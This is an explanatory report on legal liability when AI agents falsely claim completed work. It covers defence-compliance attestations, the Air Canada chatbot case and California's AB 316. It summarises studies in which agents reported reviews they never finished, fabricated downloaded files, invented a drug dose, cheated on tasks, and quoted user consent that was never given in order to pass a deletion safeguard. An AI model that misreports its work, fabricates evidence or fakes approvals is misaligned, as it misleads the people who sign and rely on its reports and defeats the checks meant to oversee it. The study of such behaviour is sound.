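# Attestation duties and liability for false completion claims made by AI agents

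## What an attestation is, and what changes when an agent writes it

An attestation is a formal statement, usually signed, that something is true, made so that others can rely on it. Executives attest to company accounts, auditors to their audits, and lawyers to the papers they file in court. Many branches of law punish people who make such statements falsely, or force them to compensate anyone who lost money as a result. AI agents now do some of the work that comes before the signature. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It then reports what it did, and sometimes the report includes checks it never ran.

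Suppose a defence contractor has to show a customer that its computer systems meet 110 security requirements. The contractor's compliance lead asks an agent to check each requirement. The agent checks 72 but reports that it verified all 110 and found every one met. A senior officer reads the report and signs a statement that the company complies. The customer relies on the statement, awards the contract and sends over sensitive files. Nobody has opened the agent's execution log, which records every tool call and result and has no entries for the other 38 requirements.

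The contractor is invented, but the 110 requirements come from a real US government standard, NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2. The Pentagon applies this standard to its suppliers through the programme set out in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Under these regulations, a contractor at Level 2 can assess itself. It enters a score in a government database ("105 out of 110" is the regulation's own example) and keeps the evidence for six years. A senior representative, the "Affirming Official", must then affirm compliance after the assessment and again every year. Subcontractors that handle the same sensitive information need their own CMMC status, so the customer in the example could be the Pentagon or a larger contractor.

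The Pentagon currently relies on that signature more than it had planned. Outside assessors were due to start checking many contractors in November 2026. In July, Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the department was suspending that phase and keeping the self-assessments "firmly in place", with government-led assessments only in select cases. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comment supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported, but Department of War's *About CMMC* still describes a programme paused in its self-assessment phase. Before CMMC, the department also relied on bidders' own representations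 that they met the standard, as Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) acknowledged.

### From completion claim to attestation

Attestation has a narrower meaning in technical standards than in ordinary usage. NIST's *Attestation*, an entry in a US government lexicon, describes an assertion that requirements have been fulfilled, "based on a decision following review". The review and the decision must therefore come before the assertion. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-sharing initiative, adds that the resulting statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Any liability has to come from another source, such as a statute, a contract or the general law of fraud and negligence. The entry also distinguishes a certification, which an outsider makes about a company, from a declaration, which the company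 makes about itself, as in the one the officer signed in the example.

A completion claim is an agent's statement that a piece of work, such as a test or review, is done. An overclaim is a completion claim that the agent's own record of its actions contradicts. "I verified all 110" is an overclaim, because the log covers only 72. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this test and reports that agents overclaimed in just over half of the reviews they left incomplete. Overclaims are easy to measure because the test requires no finding about intent or the quality of the delivered work. But an overclaim is not by itself a legal wrong, since most of the relevant law takes someone's state of mind into account.

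An agent can also mislead without overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues separately count reports in which the agent skips part of the work and doesn't mention it. If the agent had written "no failures found" and stopped there, its report would have contained no false statements, and the officer might still have signed.

### Claims about the world and claims about work done

"The control works" is a claim about the world, while "I tested the control" is a claim about work done. People often treat the two as the same, which does no harm in most offices because someone who says a control works has usually looked. An agent may not have looked, and either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose an expert later inspects the 38 unchecked requirements and finds all of them in order. The company did comply, but the agent's statement that it had verified them was still false. Or suppose an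 agent runs all 110 checks as asked and misses a badly configured firewall. Its account of its work is then true, but its conclusion about the firewall is wrong.

The two claims also require different proof. An intact execution log can settle whether the agent ran a test, often in minutes. Showing that a control did not work requires someone to reconstruct, perhaps years later, the state of a computer system on the day the officer signed.

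Some agent reports fall in between. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post on false reports by programming agents, distinguishes inventing a test from a subtler fault, where the agent reports that something works even though it could not verify it. Such a report is an unsupported claim about the world that may turn out to be true by luck.

In the CMMC affirmation, the officer attests that the company "has implemented" the requirements and will keep them in place, which is a claim about the controls themselves. The score filed with it also depends on evidence. Under the regulation, a requirement counts as "Met" only if its objectives are "satisfied based on evidence", and the evidence must be in final form. A score of 110 therefore implies that someone gathered evidence on every requirement. If the 38 controls happen to work, the affirmation may be true even though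 the score has no proper basis.

A court may also read a claim about the world as implying a claim about the work done to support it. The leading American authority is *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about what companies tell investors when they register securities for sale. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it later proves wrong, but that leaving out material facts about the inquiry behind it can create liability. Akin Gump's *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements* gives the example "we believe our conduct is lawful", which a reasonable investor takes to mean that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. If it made none, the sentence can mislead even though the company sincerely believed it.

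The reasoning in *Omnicare* extends naturally to an officer who writes "we believe we comply" while relying on checks that never took place. But the case concerned opinions addressed to investors under one securities statute, and a court considering an unqualified statement of fact to a government customer would start from different law.

### The four roles

The developer is the company that trained and supplies the model. The deployer is the business that uses an agent in its own operations or product. The user gives the agent a task and receives its report, and is often the signer, the person whose name is on the attestation. The relying party is anyone who acts on the statement, such as a customer, an investor, a court or a regulator.

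In the example, the contractor is the deployer, and it employs both the compliance lead (the user) and the officer (the signer). If the contractor instead bought a compliance product that a software vendor had built on another company's model, the vendor would be the deployer. The contractor would still employ the user and the signer, but it would also be a relying party, because it acted on the product's report before making its own statement to the customer. A developer that uses its own model to prepare its regulatory filings is the developer, deployer and signer.

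Even the developer's role can be split between firms. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that one company may train a base model, another adapt it and a third offer it as a service. They propose that each company's duty depend on its part in the chain.

### What a court has to decide

Laws on false certification differ a great deal, but nearly all of them turn on some selection from the same six questions.

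1. Whose statement is it? The agent wrote "verified", the officer signed "complies", and the company filed both. A company may want to disown the agent's words, but a Canadian tribunal refused to let Air Canada do that with its chatbot.

2. Was it false? The answer depends on whether the statement was about the world or about work done. For the 38 unchecked requirements, it may be false only in what it implies about the work.

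3. What did the maker of the statement know? Lawyers call the required state of mind scienter. The officer may have known nothing of the gap, while the log that revealed it sat on the company's own servers.

4. Who was entitled to rely on it? The customer who asked for the statement has the best case. A bank that lent money because the contractor had won the contract has a weaker one.

5. Did it matter? This is materiality: whether the falsehood mattered to the decision of the person who relied on it. The scoring rules give the customer a strong argument. Each requirement that a company fails costs it at least one point, so if the contractor had scored the 38 unchecked requirements as "Not Met", it could have filed 72 at most. Even a conditional pass takes 80% of the maximum, or 88 points. The contractor would answer that it could have finished the checks and filed an honest 110. That answer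 is only as good as the 38 controls.

6. What loss followed? If the controls worked and nobody stole the files, the customer may have lost nothing except assurance that it thought it had. Any loss will probably be pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and negligence law is often reluctant to compensate that. A statute that imposes penalties may not require a loss at all.

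### Grades of fault

The third question has several possible pass marks. Intent means that the signer knew the statement was false, or meant it to deceive. Recklessness, or reckless disregard, means making the statement despite a serious risk, known or ignored, that it is false. Negligence means falling short of the care that a reasonable person would have taken, however honest the mistake. Under strict liability the signer's state of mind and degree of care are both irrelevant, and a false statement that causes the relevant harm is enough. (American criminal law often divides intent further, into purpose and knowledge.)

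If the compliance lead had told the officer about the 38 missing checks, the false attestation was intentional. An officer who had already caught the same agent inventing checks, and signed without looking at the log, was probably reckless. One who had no such warning but never asked how the agent had reached its answer may have been negligent. How much checking is reasonable depends partly on how reliable agents are. Ayres and Balkin, writing about defamation, say that people who publish a model's output must take reasonable steps to verify it "under current conditions", and they accept that this could change once errors become rare. Judging by the overclaiming rates that Smyth and colleagues report, agents' claims of completed work still need that verification.

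Agents cause the most trouble for laws that require intent or recklessness. A human employee who lies about running a test knows the claim is false, and a court can often attribute that knowledge to the employer, but when an agent overclaims, there may be no person who knows. Ayres and Balkin warn that liability that depends on intention might immunise the use of AI. They propose holding the people and companies behind the agent to objective standards of conduct, so that nobody gets a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. Where a statute now requires recklessness or knowledge, they would ask instead whether those who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. This would be a large change in the law, because it would make contractors who were merely careless liable under rules written for dishonest or reckless ones.

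*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law needs less change. Courts have never been able to observe intent directly, so they infer it from conduct and circumstances. They also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing intent to them. On this view, a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the business behind the agent. That works more easily in contract, where outward behaviour has always mattered most, than in a fraud case where the only record of the truth is a log that no employee read.

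### Why liability has to land on a person or firm

Both pairs of scholars agree that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, pay damages or be a defendant. Gervais and Nay separate legal status from attribution, which determines whose conduct the law considers the agent's acts to be. According to a summary of their paper by the law firm Jones Walker, the candidates include developers, deployers, integrators and users. Gervais and Nay note that several US states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, but the legal person is the company.

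An older worry is that this arrangement will not last. *Machines Without Principals*, a law journal article on liability for autonomous machines, treats machines as the instruments of people and companies who can answer for them, but suggests that fully autonomous ones "may be quite different". In the abstract of a 2026 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents act without that status, and sometimes there is no identifiable human behind them.

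Attestations are less exposed to this problem than most things agents do, because the rules that require them usually also require a person's name. A CMMC affirmation, for example, must give the name, title and contact details of the Affirming Official, even if another person or an agent did the checking.

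## How often agents report work they did not do

A person who must sign an attestation has to decide how far to trust the agent that did the checking. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent said it had finished all 80 and produced a full report to support the claim, but it had opened only 11 of them.

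The most direct measurement of how often agents report work they did not do comes from OverclaimBench, a set of tests that Smyth and colleagues published through Tara Research in September 2026. They gave agents long but feasible reviews and recorded every tool call.

### How OverclaimBench works

The researchers built five review tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a check of a cloud infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. In the other two, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off or turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan. Each task contains one to four planted defects, such as a billing system that stores full card numbers or a backup job that fails but reports success. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. The tools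 worked, and the files fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of every proprietary model.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight were proprietary and ran in their developers' own command-line products. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Claude Code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

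The test for whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. A file counted if any tool the agent used returned at least one line found only in that file. An agent that saw one such line of a long file, even in keyword search results, got credit for the whole file.

The software labelled a run complete if the agent touched every file. For the other 774 runs, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's report alongside the list of untouched files and put the run in one of three groups: admissions, where the agent disclosed the gap; omissions, where it did not mention the gap; and explicit overclaims, where it claimed to have read files in full that it had never opened. The researchers then had the same model judge each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, and most disagreements were over whether a misleading report was an overclaim or an omission.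 This shows that the model's verdicts were consistent but not that they were correct, although the question was fairly simple.

### What the agents did and what they reported

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, they explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

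Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and reported that it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it skipped. GPT-5.6-terra wrote, accurately, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". Most people would take that to describe a full review, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent did not read 85 of the files.

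The same models sometimes reported exactly what they had done. In one run, Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line, reported doing so, and described 113 others it had not read as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they explicitly overclaimed, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. They missed the most, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but those admissions warned their users. These comparisons pool tasks of unequal difficulty, so the skipped files may not explain the whole difference. They probably explain much of it, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and only 1.8% of the time when they had not.

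### What a clean report is worth

The 80.4% figure covers only incomplete reviews, so it is of limited use to a signer who does not know whether a particular review is complete. The signer can, however, see whether the report discloses a gap. Agents disclosed a gap in 152 of the 1,140 runs. In the other 988, the agent had touched every file in only 366 (37%), so on these tasks a report with no disclosed gap was more likely to come from an incomplete review than from a complete one.

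The 37% figure is an upper bound because the judge did not classify the reports from the 366 complete runs. If some of those reports admitted to skimming, excluding them would lower the share. For a signer who requires every line to be read, the share is at most 22% of the 988 runs, since agents read every line in only about 220 runs (19.3% of all runs). Agents failed to report 45% of the defects planted in those 988 runs.

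An explicit claim of completeness would not have reassured the signer much. Even if all 366 complete runs had made one, there were also 409 false claims, so only 47% of the 775 claims would have been true.

The table applies the 37% calculation to each model, using Smyth and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Reports disclosing no gap | Of those, every file touched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87 | 47 | 54% |
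| Claude Opus 5 | 75 | 39 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 79 | 40 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90 | 43 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97 | 41 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90 | 33 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87 | 25 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 97 | 22 | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 80 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 92 | 18 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 988 | 366 | 37% |

Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 despite finishing fewer reviews, because it reported more of its gaps. Gemini's zero can't be compared with the other results because Gemini attempted only the two document tasks, which had the most files.

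### How far these rates carry over

The 37% comes from a small sample of five deliberately demanding tasks, so it is not a general error rate for AI agents. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by running them against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. But if agents behave better when they suspect a test, the true rates on work like this would be higher.

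Studies of everyday use give much lower numbers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. That figure leaves out milder cases, and many ordinary sessions are presumably short enough that the agent has little to skip. Smyth and colleagues cite a larger study of 20,574 sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misbehaviour episodes. This percentage is not the share of sessions that contained a false report. They also cite work that compares claims of success with the final state of the system the agent worked on.

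A check of 110 security requirements looks more like the tasks in OverclaimBench than like an everyday programming session, because it is long and repetitive and the agent can claim in one sentence to have finished it. A compliance officer would be unwise to assume that the 2% figure applies, and might later have to explain that assumption to a court.

### Splitting the work among subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether the problem could be solved by dividing the review among subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and coordinates. They did 1,200 additional runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

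Agents completed more of the work with subagents. On average, the share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 without subagents to 195 of 600 with them. But when a review was incomplete, agents with subagents were less likely to admit it, and the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The Claude models account for the increase, since the GPT models misled in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews with or without subagents.

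A signer has more reason to trust a report that discloses no gap if subagents shared the work. Without subagents, 258 of the 534 reports that disclosed no gap (48%) came from complete reviews. With subagents, 405 of 588 (69%) did. Agents with subagents were less likely to admit falling short, but they completed enough additional reviews to outweigh this.

Delegation also adds another step at which a claim can be passed on unchecked. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its system card for Opus 5 (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An officer who signs relying only on the main agent's report is also passing on claims without verifying them.

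### When the agent cannot do the task

OverclaimBench measures what agents report when they could have finished the job. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks at jobs that agents could not finish as asked. The title refers to subordinates hiding bad news from their superiors, a habit researchers have long studied in human organisations.

Their definition compares two verdicts on the same task. Let Φ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

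Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(execution record, goal),

which can happen only if the task succeeded according to the report and failed according to the record.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and added an ordinary obstacle to each. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions never encouraged the agents to deceive anyone.

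| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file fails | A definite answer, with no mention of the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | A definite answer, with no mention of the gap | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one sits beside it | An answer from the similar file, with no mention of the switch | 53.6% |
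| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | No mention that the download failed | 72.0% |
| The file to download does not exist | No mention that the download failed | 60.7% |

In the two download tasks, agents sometimes went further and wrote a fake file, saved it under the requested name and worked from it as though it were real. This happened in 22% of cases where the download tool was missing and 45% where the file did not exist, even though the researchers did not count any agent that hinted anywhere that the content was synthetic. In another task, an agent looked up a drug dose, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

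These rates are not directly comparable with OverclaimBench's. Many of the failures are closer to omissions than to overclaims, because the agent never said it had read the file but gave an answer that implied it had. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The models are also now at least a year old.

The prompt experiments will probably remain useful for longer. For three of the most deceptive models, Guo and colleagues removed instructions to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. The share of answers that hid the failure fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. A compliance template that accepts only "Met" or "Not Met" is also a fixed format, so adding a "not checked" option might help, though the researchers did not test one.

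### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that training rewards models for appearing to succeed. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding the responses that people or automated graders rate highly. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim to have completed a review can score as well as actually completing it. This does little harm on easy tasks, where doing the work is an easy way to produce the report. As tasks get longer or more tedious, the work takes more effort, while a false claim stays just as easy to make. A grader might even prefer a false report of full coverage to an honest report of partial coverage, and training would then penalise the model for disclosing what it left undone.

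Smyth and colleagues describe two ways a model could come to report work it did not do. In specification gaming, the grader cannot tell claimed work from real work, and the model learns to satisfy the grader. In goal misgeneralisation, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports, so training never distinguishes finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. The difference appears only when a customer sets a harder task. Letting graders inspect the execution log might address the first problem, and training on harder tasks might address the second.

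They did not test whether either mechanism causes overclaiming. Some support comes from OpenAI, which they say blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Guo and colleagues add that tool failures often reach an agent as a brief line of text with no penalty attached, so the agent may treat them as minor glitches and carry on. Nolan reports a different explanation from Aditya Singhal, an Amazon scientist. Human graders used to favour long answers, and developers then pushed models to be concise to save money. When developers push too far, models do less than the user asked. This might explain why agents skip files, but it does not explain why they report having read them.

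Some false reports may occur because the agent recognizes familiar material instead of checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, the runs that approved it had rewritten the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. Their reports also said that the agent had checked the argument line by line. The same failure could occur with compliance policies and contracts, which also follow familiar templates. The researchers offer this explanation as an interpretation of a few reports and do not claim to have established it.

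None of this shows that an agent that overclaims is lying. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) calls a report dishonest only if an explicit claim in it conflicts with the model's own judgment when it makes the claim. Suppose the log records a failed test and the agent reports that every test passed. If the model's written reasoning noted the failure just beforehand, the report is dishonest by this definition, assuming that the reasoning reflects the model's judgment. Without that reasoning, the log proves only that the report is false. The agent's software might, for instance, have dropped the failed result from the model's input.

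### OpenAI's attempt at a fix

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. Results for later models are uneven. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to deceive less. It hid none of its failures when the file it had to download did not exist, but it hid 62.5% when the file-reading tool failed and 72.5% when the download tool was missing.

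The three GPT-5.6 models on OverclaimBench came later still. They claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled in 93.6% of them. The benchmark has no results for o3, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Its tasks were also feasible, whereas the fix concerned impossible ones. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can learn to admit failure in situations like those it trained on without learning to report accurately in general. Smyth and colleagues expect such narrow corrections to fall short while the rest of training still rewards apparent completion.

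### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes results from an automated classifier that looks for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On a set of training tasks common to several models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison.

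These percentages are much lower than OverclaimBench's. For Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, the classifier flagged about 0.20% of episodes across all of its training tasks, yet the same model explicitly overclaimed in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. Both numbers can be right, because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases and calculated the rate over all episodes, presumably including many in which the model finished the job and had nothing to misreport. The classifier's rate is useful for tracking progress between models, but it would badly mislead a signer who took it as the chance that an agent had skipped part of a long review.

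The second measurement comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one Claude model probes another and a Claude model scores the result. One score covers false completion claims, where the model wrongly says a task is complete, successful or verified. Mythos 5.1 did better on this score than earlier models, but about the same on failing to disclose bad or lazy behaviour. It seems to have improved more at avoiding false claims than at volunteering what it skipped.

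While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also caught Fable 5.1 inventing evidence of human approval. A safeguard required the user's explicit consent before a deletion, and the model satisfied it by quoting consent the user had never written. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Even at that rate, the example matters to anyone relying on an approval record, because an agent that can write to the record can add a false approval.

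Two summaries of the earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that a large improvement on one test did not end dishonest reporting in daily use. Digital Applied (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) draws on the card's account of 886 internal sessions, where the model's recurring failures included skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

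OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Those flags are not a count of false reports, and Sol had a lot of room to improve in false reporting, having misled in 56 of its 59 incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which would make it harder to get the evidence that Xiao and colleagues need to tell a lie from a mistake.

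### Cheating rates for the newest models

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, not how often agents reported work they did not do. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

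*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as interfering with how a task is scored, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or overstepping the limits of the job. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Cheating and misreporting often go together. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), so questioning an agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its log. But an agent can also cheat and report it accurately, or overclaim without cheating in Gray Swan's sense. The agent that opened 11 files and reported 80, for example, did not have to tamper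 with a scorer or cross a boundary. A low cheating rate therefore does not show that the overclaiming rate is low. Smyth and colleagues also tested none of the models whose tracker results appear here.

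## Air Canada's chatbot and the rule that a business answers for its agent's statements

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so anyone who loses money because of its false report has to claim against a person or a business. The business may reply that the statement was the software's, not its own. Air Canada made a version of that argument in a dispute over less than C$900 and lost. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care* describes the case as apparently the only authority directly on whether a company owes its customers a duty of care over what its chatbot tells them.

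### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the outward ticket that day and the return ticket five days later, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

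Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes quickly and informally. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal held no oral hearing. Tribunal member Rivers (2024) found for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff said, although employers have long been liable for what their employees tell customers. Rivers read the argument as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often quote it as Air Canada's own.

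Rivers rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. On this reasoning, the chatbot's answer was Air Canada's own statement, rather than the act of an employee whose fault passes to the employer. The remaining question was whether Air Canada had been careless in making that statement.

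### The elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. Its statement must have been untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The claimant must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

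Rivers readily found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that the chatbot's answer was false because it contradicted the airline's own policy.

The finding of negligence has less support. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, but had no evidence about how anyone had built, tested or monitored it. The airline did not disclose what kind of chatbot it was. Rivers in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. A business with records of thorough testing could defend itself better. That would be harder for a deployer whose agent falsely claimed to have completed a task, because the execution log would have shown the error and the deployer would have to explain why nobody checked it.

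Air Canada had a respectable argument that Moffatt should not have relied on the chatbot's answer, since it linked to the correct rule. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another or know which part to believe. Most people who rely on an attestation have a stronger case than Moffatt did, because they have no link to the record that contradicts it.

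Moffatt also had to show a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and compared what Moffatt paid with what the bereavement fares would have cost. The only evidence of those fares was Moffatt's account of a phone call in which an employee had quoted about $380 each way. Air Canada offered no other figure, and Rivers inferred that it had none that would help. The award was $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in all. (The decision's own figures should have produced damages of $670.88. Two slips in addition cost Moffatt $20.)

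The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. It is still an open question whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

### How much weight the decision carries

A small-claims tribunal's ruling does not bind any court. In a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially", but expected many similar cases to follow. Sookman (2024) viewed it more favourably in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary published two days after the ruling, calling it a milestone, but an incremental one, because earlier cases had already considered people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

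The facts were also simple. The chatbot addressed Moffatt directly, so Rivers did not have to consider how far a duty extends beyond the immediate recipient. The chatbot's false statement was about the airline's policy, not about work it had done. The reasoning does not depend on that difference, and a court that found it persuasive would probably apply it to a completion claim too.

### Electronic agents in American contract law

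American legislators dealt with a related problem around 2000, when companies were starting to let computers place and accept orders. Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing each step, and it lets two such programs form a binding contract even if nobody on either side knew about it or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a party likewise cannot escape a contract or other record solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to that party.

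That last condition leaves much to other law because E-SIGN has no test for when an action is attributable. Under the uniform act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's own act, which the other side can prove in any manner. The act's official comments treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

These statutes establish little more than who made a false report. A contractor could not argue that its filing was void because software had prepared it. But a valid filing can still be false, and a customer who relied on it would need another law, such as negligence or fraud, to recover a loss.

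### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has since barred this defence through AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill to bar this defence in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it cited Air Canada's attempt but knew of no defendant who had succeeded. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*. Under the final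 text, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces, a defendant may still raise any other defence, dispute causation or foreseeability, and point to the fault of "any other person or entity". An AI agent is presumably neither, so a business can blame the vendor that supplied the software but cannot assign part of the blame to the software itself.

No published ruling appears to have applied AB 316 yet. Even its supporters on the committee's list did not expect it to make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove, and one of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, stressed that the burden of proof stays where it was. In a fraud case, for instance, a contractor could still deny scienter, which the plaintiff has to prove, by saying that none of its people knew about the skipped checks. A plaintiff might answer that this amounts to the forbidden defence, but the better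 reading is probably that AB 316 leaves the mental element of fraud unchanged.

### The FTC chair on agents as tools

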